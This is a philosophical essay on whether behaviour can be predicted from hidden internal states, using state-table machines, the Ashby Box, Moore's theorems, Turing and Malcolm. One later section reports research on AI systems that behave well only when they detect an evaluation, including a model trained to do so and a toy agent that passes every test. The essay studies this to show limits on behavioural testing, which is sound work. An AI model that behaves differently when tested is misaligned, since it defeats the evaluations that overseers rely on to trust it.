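# Predicting behaviour from internal states and the mechanistic account of mind

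## Systems with few outputs and many internal states

Mechanism, in the philosophy of mind, is the thesis that bodily states, chiefly brain states, together with general laws fully explain human behaviour and would be enough to predict it. One argument for the thesis starts from simple machines. A device with a couple of switches and a couple of lamps can respond so irregularly that its user suspects a fault, chance, or even a will of its own. Yet the responses may follow a fixed rule that depends on a condition hidden inside the casing. Someone who knows the condition and the rule can predict which lamp will light. People also surprise one another, and most of what goes on inside them is hidden too. This similarity can suggest that people are machines of the same sort, and that their behaviour seems spontaneous only because the mechanism is out of sight.

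To see what this argument needs, it helps to have a machine small enough to write out in full.

### A box with two switches

The inputs of a system are the things done to it that an outside observer can see, and its outputs are the visible things it does in response. Together they make up its external states. Its internal state is the condition inside it that, together with the next input, fixes the next output and the next condition (or, in a machine with some chance in it, makes them probable). The transition rule gives the next internal state and the output for each pair of internal state and input:

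(next state, output) = f(state, input)

A black box is a system that someone studies only through its inputs and outputs.

Suppose a box has two switches (A and B), two lamps (green and red), and two internal states that nobody outside can see. Its transition rule has four lines.

| Internal state | Switch pressed | Lamp | Next internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | green | 1 |
| 1 | B | red | 2 |
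| 2 | A | red | 1 |
| 2 | B | green | 2 |

Suppose the box starts in state 1 and someone presses A, A, B, A, A. The lamps light green, green, red, red, green. A user who expects each switch to have its own lamp will find A unreliable, because it gave red once and green the other three times. A reader of the table can see that pressing B moved the box to state 2, where A gives red, and that the next press of A moved it back to state 1.

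The table also shows that every press of A leaves the box in state 1 and every press of B leaves it in state 2, so the internal state is only a trace of the last press. The lamp is green when a press repeats the one before and red when it differs. The physicist Heinz von Foerster (2003) showed in *Understanding Understanding*, a collection of his papers, that one can sometimes rewrite a machine in this way, replacing its internal state with a history of inputs and outputs. He warned against calling the result memory, because the state gives the machine no way to recover its past. State 2 shows only that B was pressed last, not which buttons were pressed before that.

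He also cautioned that a stimulus an experimenter presents to an animal may not be an input at all, because the animal may ignore it. He thought the activity of the incoming nerve fibres was a better candidate. Deciding what counts as an input is part of building the model, and the modeller can get it wrong.

### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Von Foerster called a machine trivial if it always gives the same output for the same input. The box would be trivial if it were stuck in state 1, where A gives green and B gives red. In a non-trivial machine, the internal state changes, and the responses change with it. Each change of state in effect turns the machine into a different trivial machine. In state 2, the box gives red for A and green for B.

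The difference matters because the number of possible machines grows so fast. If a machine has two switches and each press lights one of two lamps, there are only four possible trivial machines, and a tester needs two presses to identify which one it is. With two internal states, the transition rule has four lines, each with four possible entries, which makes 4⁴ = 256 different rules. Adding more states and switches increases the number very steeply.

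The standard illustration is the Ashby Box, which W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, is said to have built at von Foerster's laboratory in the 1960s. Fischer and Cretu (2023), in a chapter of *Frictions*, describe it as an aluminium case with two toggle switches and two lamps, now held in the University of Illinois Archives. Fischer handled it at demonstrations in 2008. The two switches allow four input patterns, and the two lamps allow four output patterns. Flipping either switch changes the lamps in a way that users find highly unpredictable, and the box's successive keepers never let anyone look inside.

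Accounts of the box's interior are therefore shaky. Von Foerster told a story of graduate students who sat up all night filling in tables, until Ashby told them the next day that there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. Von Foerster also said the box had four internal states. These figures are inconsistent, because four input patterns, four output patterns and four states allow only 16¹⁶ possible rules, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Fischer and Cretu trusted the figure of 10¹²⁶ and used it to work out the number of states. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign one of four output patterns to each of four input patterns, and each internal state selects one of them. The power of 256 closest to 10¹²⁶ is the 52nd, which suggests 52 states, the same as the number of positions on a type of rotary switch once common in telephone exchanges. The match is suggestive, but it depends on one remembered number.

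They then built two remakes around such switches, one with 26 positions and one with 52, in which every flip of a toggle moves the rotor one position. They reported that using the remakes felt much like using the original. They also calculated that predicting the 52-position version completely would require 416 bits for the wiring and about 6 more for the rotor's current position. The two-state box above needs nine bits, eight for the table and one for the state.

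People have drawn different lessons from the device. Stuart Umpleby, in a recollection posted on a blog as *Anecdotes* (2013), reasoned that if nobody can work out such a simple box, it must be far harder to work out how a person thinks. Glanville (2003), in *Machines of Wonder and Elephants that Float through Air*, held that von Foerster valued the non-trivial machine because it could surprise people, and disliked schooling that makes people predictable. Cretu (2019), in *Learning the Ashby Box*, read Ashby's journal as suggesting that the box stood for the environment in which an artificial brain would have to operate, rather than for a mind. The device by itself does not support any particular view of human beings, but it does show that intelligent people can fail to work out a fully mechanical object with two switches, even with all night to study it.

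### Determined, predictable, predicted

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Its best-known statement comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), which grew out of a lecture of 1795. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and was vast enough to do the calculation. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for such an intelligence, which would know the future as well as the past.

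In terms of the box, Laplace's intelligence has the rule, the current state and unlimited capacity to apply the one to the other. A person who knows the table and knows that the box is in state 1 can predict only that A would give green and B would give red. To predict which lamp will light, that person must also know which switch someone will press. Laplace's intelligence doesn't need to be given this separately, because whoever presses the switch is part of the world whose state it knows. Von Foerster did the same on a smaller scale by coupling an organism to its environment. He treated both as machines with internal states and fed the outputs of each into the other. The pair has no outside input, so its starting values and rules determine everything that follows.

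Laplace extended the thesis to the will, holding that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it. He based this on the principle that nothing happens without a cause, which he took as evident and did not test. He cited astronomy as an example of successful prediction, above all the comet whose return Halley had announced for late 1758 or early 1759. He then supposed that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the two differ only because of our ignorance. Physicists have since dropped that assumption, at least on the usual reading of quantum theory, in which some outcomes are not determined by anything that came before.

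Discussions of Laplace's intelligence often confuse three ideas. A system is determined if its state, its rule and its inputs fix what it does, whether or not anybody knows them. It is predictable in principle if a correct prediction is possible once practical shortages of data, time and computing power are set aside. A claim of this kind has to specify the predictor, since an engineer with the wiring diagram can predict what a student with only the switches cannot. People predict a system in practice if their predictions are in fact correct. Laplace asserted that the world is determined and that it is predictable in principle for his imagined intelligence, but he wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from that intelligence.

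With the predictor named, some apparent contradictions go away. Von Foerster described non-trivial machines as both "synthetically determined" and unpredictable. The builder has settled the rule, and the tester outside cannot find it. (The same list, as printed, also calls them analytically determinable. The lecture around it argues at length for the opposite, so this is probably a misprint.)

In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, Mark Hadley, a physicist at the University of Warwick, describes a fully deterministic fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea when someone inserts a coin, then drinks it or leaves it. The first version drinks every time, the second drinks every other time, and the third follows a rule that adds a second wheel turning at a seventh of the speed. An onlooker can no longer predict when the third version will drink. An engineer still can, but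 only by knowing both the design and the current position of the wheels. Ten cogs with ten gear ratios each would give ten billion internal states, and a cog that shifted the lever once in 999,983 turns would make the automaton look almost spontaneous.

Behaviour can also be predictable without being determined. If the two-lamp box follows a rule with real chance in it, so that A in state 1 lights green 99 times in 100, then no state of the box determines the lamp, but anyone who always bets on green will be right nearly every time. Successful prediction also does not require knowledge of the full internal state. The gas laws accurately describe the average behaviour of a gas, although nobody can track its molecules. Prediction can fail, however, when the predictor can affect the system, since a device that receives a forecast of its own behaviour can be built to do something else.

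### Three claims

The view that runs from machines to minds consists of three claims:

1. Hidden internal states account for behaviour that looks spontaneous.
2. Whoever knows the internal states and the transition rule can derive the behaviour.
3. Human minds are therefore mechanisms.

The claim about spontaneity explains many cases well. Von Foerster worked out one on paper, in which an imaginary animal with eight internal states runs a Y-shaped maze. In states 1 to 4 it turns left and gets a shock, which moves it up one state. In states 5 to 8 it turns right, finds food and stays in the same state. An experimenter who does not know the starting state, and thinks all eight equally likely, can give only the odds of a right turn, which are 4 in 8 on the first run, 5 in 8 on the second, and so on up to certainty on the fifth. The result looks like gradual, chancy learning, although the animal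 follows a fixed rule throughout and the odds reflect only the experimenter's ignorance of its starting state.

But the claim can be false of a given system. An erratic box might have no changing internal state and respond to a third input that nobody thought of, such as the light in the room. Or it might contain a truly random process. Hadley argues that a sealed box driven by a quantum random process would be indistinguishable in practice from one driven by a stored list of random numbers or by sufficiently complicated clockwork. Hadley takes this to undercut any evidence for undetermined choice. I think it equally undercuts any attempt to show from behaviour alone that the choices were determined.

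The claim about derivation is true of the two-lamp box by construction, because the table lists what the box will do. For any other system, the claim must be justified. If the rule involves chance, complete knowledge gives only probabilities. If the inputs are unknown, it gives only statements of the form "if A, then green". There may also be a state that no actual predictor could measure, or a rule that none could apply in time. Hidden states could then still be the source of the surprises, even though nobody could derive the behaviour from them.

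Extending the argument to human minds requires evidence that no such box can provide. A transition rule does not specify what its states are made of. Von Foerster left the interpretation of his states open, so they might belong to a whole animal, a single nerve cell or a molecule. Similarly, the earlier remakes of the Ashby Box run on a telephone switch, while a later hand-held version, which Xu and Bacon (2025) discuss in *The Ashby Box as Situated Object within Context*, runs on a microcontroller. An immaterial soul with two states could satisfy the four lines of the table as well as a relay does, so even a perfect table for a person would leave open whether the states in it were bodily. The mechanistic account is also meant to explain behaviour fully, and a table that always predicts the right lamp may explain very little about why it lights.

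Mechanism could still be true even though this argument for it is poor. If people's surprising choices came mostly from inputs that observers had missed, the claim about spontaneity would be wrong, but brain states might still explain everything people do.

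## What an observer outside can learn about internal states

Anyone who knows a machine's transition rule and current internal state can predict how it will respond to the next input. An outside observer knows neither, but can try to infer both by pressing switches and recording which lamps light. If this always worked, a psychologist with enough time could learn a person's internal states from behaviour alone, without brain scans. How well it works depends on how many different machines could have produced the same record, and on what the observer can safely assume about them.

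### Counting the candidates

Suppose a system has n possible inputs, m possible outputs and s internal states, each with its own label. Its table has n·s lines, one for each pair of state and input. Each line names one of m outputs and one of s next states, so there are m·s ways to fill it in. The number of possible tables is therefore

(m·s)^(n·s)

For two switches, two lamps and two states, this gives 256 possible tables, the figure for the two-lamp box. The number rises to 46,656 with three states, about 17 million with four, and about 10²⁶ with ten. Four inputs, four outputs and four states allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tables.

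A box with four inputs and four outputs would need 18 states by this formula to exceed the 10¹²⁶ in von Foerster's story about the Ashby Box. Fischer and Cretu got 52 states from the same 10¹²⁶ because they assumed that the states follow a fixed order, which is right for a rotary switch that always steps forward.

The formula also counts some machines more than once. In 64 of the 256 tables for the small box, both states give the same responses, so the box behaves like one of the four trivial machines. The other 192 tables form pairs that differ only in how the states are labelled. An outside observer could therefore tell apart at most 100 machines, 96 with two states and 4 trivial ones.

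Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) proved in *Deterministic Automata* that, for any finite machine, merging all the states that respond alike to every sequence of inputs gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and that this machine is unique apart from its labels. Tests from outside can at best identify this smallest machine, because they cannot detect a spare state that duplicates another.

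### Moore's theorems

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward F. Moore published a study of what experiments on inputs and outputs can reveal about deterministic machines with finitely many states. He proved a theorem about a tester who does not have the machine's state table. Whatever experiment the tester runs, there are other machines that would have given the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish them from the one tested. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes the theorem in full.

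The two-lamp box shows why. Suppose someone presses its switches a thousand times and every result fits the four-line table. A machine with more states could use the extra ones to count presses, behave identically for the first thousand, and then light only red. One more press might rule out that machine, but not one that counts to two thousand. Fields concluded that observation can set a lower limit on the number of states in a system, but never an upper one.

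Observation alone cannot prove that a model includes every state. This is partly the ordinary risk of generalising from experience, and a tester would be odd to worry about hidden counters. Fields stressed that the theorem leaves scientists free to build models and test them.

A tester who knows a limit on the number of states can eventually predict a box perfectly. Suppose the tester has good reason to believe that the box has at most four states. There are then finitely many candidates, each consisting of a table and a current state. Whenever two remaining candidates would respond differently to some sequence of presses, the tester can try that sequence and rule out at least one of them. Because the list is finite, this process must end, and the candidates that remain agree about every future response, even if the tester hasn't learned about states that the box has left for good. But with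 four inputs and four outputs, the list starts with about 7 × 10¹⁹ candidates, and testers usually find out that a box has at most four states by opening it.

Moore's other theorem applies even to a tester who has the whole table. He proved that in some machines, any two states respond differently to some sequence of inputs, yet no experiment is sure to reveal which state the machine started in. The two-lamp box becomes such a machine if we add a third state, which it occupies only before anyone has pressed anything.

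| Internal state | Press A | Press B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (last press was A) | green, go to 1 | red, go to 2 |
| 2 (last press was B) | red, go to 1 | green, go to 2 |
| 3 (no press yet) | green, go to 1 | green, go to 2 |

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the box is fresh. Pressing A would separate state 3 from state 2, and pressing B would separate it from state 1, but the tester has to press one of them first. If the tester presses A and the lamp is green, the box started in state 1 or state 3. Either way it is now in state 1, and nothing it does later will depend on which it was. Pressing B first makes states 2 and 3 indistinguishable in the same way, so no sequence of presses can prove that the box started in state 3.

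Two boxes in the same condition would solve the problem, because the tester could press A on one and B on the other, and only a fresh pair would give two greens. Nobody can supply a second copy of a person in the same condition. The tester loses only information about the box's past, however. After a single press, the tester knows the box's current state and can predict how it will respond to any later press.

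*Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text on a University of Auckland website, compares Moore's result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can measure both the position and the momentum of a particle. In both cases, an experiment that answers one question changes the system so that no later experiment can answer a second. The analogy fails once someone opens the box, because that person can read off state 3, whereas on the usual interpretation of quantum theory a particle does not have both an exact position and an exact momentum to read.

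An observer can also predict a machine's behaviour without being able to identify the operation that produces it. Von Foerster considered machines whose output becomes their next input, which often settle into a stable value or cycle. For example, if someone keeps pressing the square-root key on a calculator, any positive number will end up at 1. An observer who sees only the settled value can predict the next one, but cannot tell which operation is at work, because repeated fourth roots also end up at 1. Von Foerster held that it is impossible in principle to find out what generates such a stability. That seems too strong, at least for an observer who also sees the values before the machine settles. Starting from 16, square roots give 4 and then 2, while fourth roots give 2 and then about 1.19.

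### Turing's programme

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described a small programme he had put on the computer at Manchester. It used 1,000 units of storage, less than one per cent of the machine's total. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number not yet tried.

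Turing was responding to an argument that people cannot be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do. He separated rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, which hold whether or not anybody follows them on purpose. People plainly lack a complete set of rules of conduct, but laws of behaviour may still govern them. We can look for such laws only by observation, and failing to find them, however long we search, does not show that there are none. If observers could always find a machine's laws within a reasonable time (he suggested a thousand years), they should be able to work out a small programme he had written, and he did not believe they could.

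This is a good reply to anyone who infers from people's unpredictability that they are not machines. It does not support the conclusion that they are, because watching a machine does not normally reveal whether it has a random element, as Turing noted.

How hard the programme is to predict also depends on who is trying. Turing measured storage by the base-two logarithm of the number of possible states, so 1,000 units can hold about 10³⁰¹ different contents. A sixteen-figure reply carries about 53 bits, so at best some nineteen replies would contain enough information to identify the programme, for someone who knew how the Manchester machine worked and how much storage the programme used. That person would still have to search the 10³⁰¹ possibilities. A predictor with unlimited computing power might need only a short record, while a human observer could collect replies for centuries and still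 be unable to predict the next one.

### A simple process that needs a large predictor

An observer who knows a process's transition rule can still need far more states to predict the process than it needs to run. *The Ammann Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a hidden process with two states, here called P and Q, that prints a 0 or a 1 at each step. From P, it prints 0 and either stays in P or moves to Q. From Q, it either stays in Q and prints 0 or moves to P and prints 1. Suppose the two options in each state are equally likely.

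Someone who can see the state has an easy job. In P the next symbol is certain to be 0, and in Q it is a coin toss. Someone who sees only the symbols knows the state for certain just after a 1, when the process must be in P. After that, each 0 makes Q more likely. After one 0 the chance that the next symbol is a 1 is 1/4, after two it is 1/3, after three it is 3/8, and after n zeros it is

n / (2(n + 1))

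This number approaches 1/2 and never repeats. A perfect predictor in the form of a table, with a fixed forecast for each state, therefore needs a separate state for every possible length of run. That requires infinitely many states, even though the process itself has only two.

Replies to the post showed that the gap exists but has little practical importance for this process. Instead of using a table of states, a predictor can count the zeros since the last 1 and put the count into a formula. A count of a million takes only 20 bits. Even a table that stopped counting at 99 would never be wrong by more than half a percentage point.

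Another reply quoted a better example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which each line of a list gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Whoever writes the list only has to multiply. To predict the rest of a line from its first number, a reader has to factor that number, which takes far more computation when the primes are large. The reader therefore needs more computing power than the writer, and a longer record of earlier lines would not help.

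The post also suggests that a brain with this kind of difficulty predicting its own actions might attribute them to free will. It offers no evidence that brains have this difficulty, and the two-state example cannot provide any.

### Predicting AI systems from their behaviour

Two recent results apply the same kind of reasoning to AI systems. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked when an observer who has watched a system in one setting can predict its choices in another. Their main assumptions favour the observer. The system acts as if it has a world model, a representation of what causes what, and always picks the option the model ranks highest. In the observed setting, the model is right about the effects of every option. The observer sees the circumstances, the choices and the outcomes, including the score the system is trying to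 maximise, and has seen every option tried.

One of their examples is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, where a patient's blood pressure, which has two possible levels, also affects the outcome. The observer now wants to know what the system will do for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one of these levels. Bellot and colleagues wrote down two world models that fit the observed data equally well. The models imply these rates of good outcomes:

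| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed setting, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

In the original setting, the system will choose treatment 1 whichever model it has. Once patients take the second drug, a system with the first model will still choose treatment 1, but a system with the second model will switch to treatment 0. No amount of data from the original setting can show which treatment the system will then choose.

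They also proved exactly when an observer can rule an option out. Suppose the new setting fixes some variable at the value z, and the system has no other information about the case. The observer can be sure that the system will not choose option d* if, for some other option d,

P_d(good, z) > P_d*(good, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here P_d(good, z) is the share of observed cases under option d in which the variable already had the value z and the outcome was good, and P_d*(z) is the share under d* in which it had that value. Nobody has seen how the remaining cases would turn out with the variable at z, so the formula counts all of them as failures for d and as successes for d*. If d still comes out ahead, it is the better option in every world model that fits the data. In the medical example, 40% of patients already have the relevant blood pressure. Treatment 1 scores 0.4 at worst, against 0.8 at best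 for treatment 0, and treatment 0 scores 0.2 at worst, against 1 at best for treatment 1, so the observer can exclude neither treatment.

Behaviour is therefore sometimes enough for prediction, especially when the new setting resembles cases that were already common in the old one. Watching the system in several settings also helps. But if the observer knows only that something about a variable will change, not how it will change, no record of behaviour can rule out any option. Bellot and colleagues showed that the observer can allow for small errors in the world model, or for a system that pursues a goal closely related to the observed score, but the predictions become less definite. If the relation between the system's goal and the score is completely unknown, the observer can infer nothing about the system's choices elsewhere. A cruder system, such as one that gives everybody treatment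 1, would be easier to predict, but the observer couldn't tell from the record alone that it was crude.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a theorem about tests of whether a system pursues the aims its developers intend. The theorem assumes that testers observe a finite set of interactions, that the systems under consideration include some whose behaviour can depend on signs of a test, and that two of the systems behave alike in every tested interaction but differently in some others. No such test can determine which of the two is being tested, because every possible test record is as likely to come from one system as from the other.

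The theorem follows almost entirely from the assumption that two such systems exist, so it is only as interesting as that assumption is realistic. Santos-Grueiro described the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. This establishes that ordinary training can produce the behaviour, but not how often it arises unintentionally.

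In a toy example from the same paper, an agent crosses a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of those in later use do. An agent that takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not will pass every test.

The paper also shows that the less a system can tell whether it is being tested, the less its overall pattern of actions can differ between testing and use. Tests that closely resemble real use are therefore more informative, but they still miss situations too rare to come up in testing, as with Moore's hidden counter. Reading a network's activations directly would provide a different kind of evidence.

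### Fischer's objection

The unpredictability described so far comes from what an observer doesn't know. Von Foerster also used the non-trivial machine to portray the way people surprise one another. Fischer (2013), in *Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas*, objected that it is a poor model of human spontaneity. He showed that the non-trivial machine has the same structure as Enigma, the German cipher machine, in which each keypress turns a rotor and so changes how the machine will encipher the next letter. Enigma's output looked erratic to anyone who didn't know the settings, but it is hard to see anything spontaneous in it.

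Fischer added that the machine does not account for von Foerster's invention of it, even though von Foerster held that a complete theory of the brain has to account for the writing of that theory. Fischer called his own study informal and speculative.

The comparison with Enigma is effective against the view that being unpredictable from outside is enough for spontaneity. It is much weaker as an argument that people are not machines with internal states. Any deterministic device with finitely many states has the form of either a trivial or a non-trivial machine, so sharing that form with Enigma implies very little about what a device can do. Turing pointed out that one digital computer, with enough storage and speed, can imitate any such device. A fixed set of outputs doesn't prevent novelty either, since 26 letters are enough to write down a new idea.

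*Mind and Machine* (2020) takes a more hopeful view of such devices, arguing that one can build non-trivial machines from trivial ones and that interactions between trivial machines may be the ultimate source of the mind. The first claim is right, since the two-lamp box consists of two fixed tables, one for the lamp and one for the next state, with the state fed back into both. But Enigma also consists of predictable parts, so having such parts cannot distinguish a mind from a cipher machine.

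Fischer's point about invention is harder to answer. Suppose someone had a complete table for von Foerster's brain. If they also knew his internal state and inputs, they could have predicted every pen stroke he made when he first wrote down the non-trivial machine. They might still have no idea that the strokes described a machine, or why anyone would find it interesting.

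## The argument from prediction to mechanism

Nobody has a complete state table for a human brain, but philosophers described people as machines long before anyone wrote such tables or recorded from a nerve. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that reasoning is "nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting names. He compared the heart to a spring, the nerves to strings and the joints to wheels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* counts him as a forerunner of the idea that thinking is computation, which different kinds of physical system could carry out.

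Descartes had held that animals are machines but that people also have an immaterial soul. In *Man a Machine* (1747), the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie rejected the immaterial soul and pointed out that illness, food, wine and opium change what people think and feel.

Neither man offered a law from which anyone could predict what a particular person would do next. The modern form of the thesis holds that such laws can be found. One of its clearest statements comes from an opponent, the American philosopher Norman Malcolm, who argued that it leaves no room for intentions. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm (1968) took mechanism to be determinism applied to every organism with a nervous system. He assumed a neurophysiological theory that could explain and predict all movements of human bodies except those caused by outside forces. The theory need not cover the movement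 of a man's arm when someone else lifts it, but it must cover his movements when he hails a taxi, plays chess or writes an essay. A spoken order counts as a stimulus rather than an outside force, so if a man gets up when told to, the theory must explain his movement, starting from the sound waves reaching his ears.

The theory's laws have this form: if an organism has structure S and is in neural state q, it will make movement m. They give sufficient conditions for the movement without reference to desires, goals or intentions. Malcolm added that no such theory existed.

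In the terms of a state table, q is an internal state, m is an output, and S plays the role of the table. Malcolm's laws have no separate term for inputs, because he treated sounds, smells and food as acting through changes in the nerves. They also have no term for the next state. A theory with only these laws could predict one movement from each known state, but someone would have to measure the brain again before every new prediction. To predict a person's movements throughout a game of chess, the theory would also need laws for how q changes.

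### The premises

The argument for mechanism runs as follows:

1. The state of a person's nervous system, together with the inputs reaching it, fixes how the person will behave next, or fixes the probabilities.
2. General laws connect these states and inputs with the behaviour.
3. Anything whose behaviour someone could predict in this way is a mechanism.
4. Therefore people are mechanisms.

The first premise is empirical. It would be false if two nervous systems in exactly the same state, with the same inputs, had different chances of producing a given movement, perhaps because a soul intervened in one of them. It would also be false if something elsewhere in the body made the difference, such as a hormone that had not yet reached the brain. A mechanist can fix this second problem by counting the hormone as part of the state.

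The second premise is also empirical, and it does not follow from the first. The table for the two-lamp box is useful because the box keeps returning to the same two states, so what is learned from one occurrence of a state applies to the next. A brain may never be in exactly the same state twice, in which case a list of what followed each of its states would record the past but predict nothing. A predictive law has to cover states that have not yet occurred, for instance by relating the movement to measurable quantities. Malcolm's "structure S" raises the same difficulty. If every brain has its own structure, and learning alters it, a law about organisms of structure S might apply to only one person, and only briefly.

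The third premise concerns the meaning of the word "mechanism", so no experiment could test it. If a mechanism is anything whose behaviour someone could predict from its internal states and inputs by general laws, the premise is true by definition, and the conclusion only repeats the first two premises. If a mechanism is what an engineer would mean by the word, a set of parts whose interactions produce the behaviour, the conclusion is stronger, but the premise needs its own argument. A reader can easily accept the premise in the first sense and then read the conclusion in the second.

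The weak sense must also exclude some trivial successes. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, pointed out that once an organism is dead, some machine could reproduce the complete list of its inputs and outputs. They also credited the philosopher Hilary Putnam with observing that anything is a one-state machine if we decide that nothing counts as a change of state. Neither fact helps anyone predict what a living person will do. The laws must be available before the behaviour occurs, and they must mention states that affect it.

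### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing accepted something close to the third premise. He thought that something is subject to laws of behaviour if and only if it is a machine of some sort. This allowed him to identify the error in the argument that people cannot be machines because they lack a complete set of rules.

If the argument is about rules of conduct, the conclusion does not follow, because a clock is a machine even though it has no rules of conduct to act on.

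The reasoning becomes valid if it refers to laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. The argument is then that every machine is subject to such laws, people are not, and so people are not machines. But the claim that people are not subject to such laws now has no support, because failing to find them does not show that there are none. The lack of known rules therefore neither refutes nor confirms the premises of the argument for mechanism.

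Turing did not think that a person has a state table in the strict sense. The nervous system is continuous, and a small error about the size of one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the size of the next. He argued that a digital computer could still imitate a continuous machine. If an analogue calculator gives slightly varying values for π, the computer can pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator will not notice the difference. This is enough for imitation, which was Turing's concern, but not for a mechanist who wants to predict which value the calculator will print next.

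### Mental states as machine states

Even a perfect theory of Malcolm's kind would predict only movements. To conclude that minds are mechanisms, one also needs an account of how beliefs, desires and pains relate to the states in the theory. Functionalism offers one. It holds that a state is a pain because of the role it plays, whatever it consists of. In a simplified version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause distress, wincing and a desire to be rid of it. A certain kind of nerve activity might play that role in people, while something made of silicon might play it in a Martian.

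In the 1960s Putnam gave this idea a precise form called machine functionalism. He proposed that any creature with a mind has a machine table like that of the two-lamp box, though its lines may give probabilities rather than certain outcomes. On his account, the creature's mental states are the states in the table.

The machine-table account improved on behaviourism, which tried to define mental states as dispositions to behave in certain ways. Someone who believes that it will rain can still leave the umbrella at home because they enjoy getting wet. In a machine table, a state can lead to different behaviour depending on which other states come before or after it, so the belief need not have any typical behaviour of its own.

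Functionalism implies that if neural states play the roles of beliefs and desires, then a theory of neural states is a theory of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a non-physical state could also play the role of pain, so functionalism does not imply mechanism in Malcolm's sense.

Block and Fodor accepted much of this but denied that mental states are the states listed in a machine table. One reason is that such a machine is in only one state at a time, whereas people feel and think several things at once, and what they do depends on the combination. Taking an umbrella, for example, requires a belief about rain and a desire to stay dry at the same time. Several machines running in parallel would be a better model of people. A single machine could imitate them all, but each of its states would then correspond to a whole combination of mental states rather than to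 one belief.

Machine tables also distinguish states too finely. A second two-lamp box might differ from the first in only one entry, so that pressing B in state 2 lights red instead of green. Its state 2 is then a different state from the first box's state 2. Its state 1 is different too, because pressing B there leads to a different state, so the two boxes have no state in common. By the same reasoning, if one person would most probably say "damn" on stubbing a toe and another would say "darn", they could never have the same pain, or share any other mental state.

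A third difficulty is that a table lists only finitely many states, while people can believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, and so on without end, if we set aside the limits of memory and lifespan. Block and Fodor took this to be an empirical fact about how people represent arithmetic. They also noted that many beliefs are not episodes. A person who speaks French is sometimes in the middle of speaking it, but nobody is ever in the middle of believing that Paris is in France. Every state in a table, by contrast, is one that the machine can be in at some moment.

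Another of their objections applies to any account that defines mental states by causal role alone, not just to machine tables. Two states might have the same causes and effects even though one feels like pain and the other feels like nothing. If this is possible, no such account can be right. They mentioned possible replies, including that the laws of nature might rule out such a difference, but did not settle the question.

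The objections to tables are compatible with mechanism. Block and Fodor distinguished the states listed in a table from computational states, which include any condition describable in terms of inputs, outputs and listed states, such as having just run through 372 states. Beliefs might be computational states. If so, someone who knew a person's complete table and current state could predict every movement but would still have to work out which features of the table amount to a belief about the weather.

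### Whether a prediction explains

Malcolm's definition requires a theory that both explains and predicts. He treated explanation and prediction as nearly the same. In his scheme, one explains a movement by deducing it from the law and the fact that the organism was in state q. A prediction has the same form, with the tenses changed.

The argument from prediction to mechanism follows a view that the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. They held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts, and that the same deduction, made before the event, would have been a prediction. In 1965 Hempel still firmly held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he left open the claim that the argument for mechanism needs, that every good prediction could serve as an explanation.

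Two well-known examples count against the argument. A falling barometer lets people predict a storm but does not explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The other example, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, concerns a flagpole. If the sun stands at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow on level ground. Given the angle, one can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. The laws of optics support both deductions equally well, but only the first is an explanation.

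If someone presses A on the two-lamp box and the green lamp lights, the table implies that the box was in state 1. It was in that state because of an earlier press of A or its condition when it left the workshop, not because the lamp lit.

Some other process might produce both a movement and the brain activity that reliably comes before it, just as a drop in air pressure both lowers a barometer's needle and helps bring on a storm. An intervention can help to show whether the activity causes the movement. Pushing the needle down does not bring on a storm, and if artificially producing the brain activity never produces the movement, the activity is probably not its cause.

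A prediction from the complete neural state cannot leave out a neural cause, since the state includes everything the nerves are doing. But it may not show which part of the state mattered. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver called for more than prediction in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). They defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. It could be a law that whenever one nerve cell fires, its neighbour fires a moment later. A description of the mechanism would have to add that the first cell releases molecules, which cross the gap between the cells and bind to receptors on the second, letting charged particles in.

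A transition rule gives the starting and finishing conditions and may leave out everything between them. Someone who has only the table can predict a box's behaviour without knowing whether a rotary switch or a microcontroller is inside. Malcolm's imagined theory leaves out less than a bare table, because it includes chemical changes, nerve pulses and muscles. A mechanist who had that theory would have a good part of a mechanistic explanation because of those details, not because the predictions succeed.

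### Centaur

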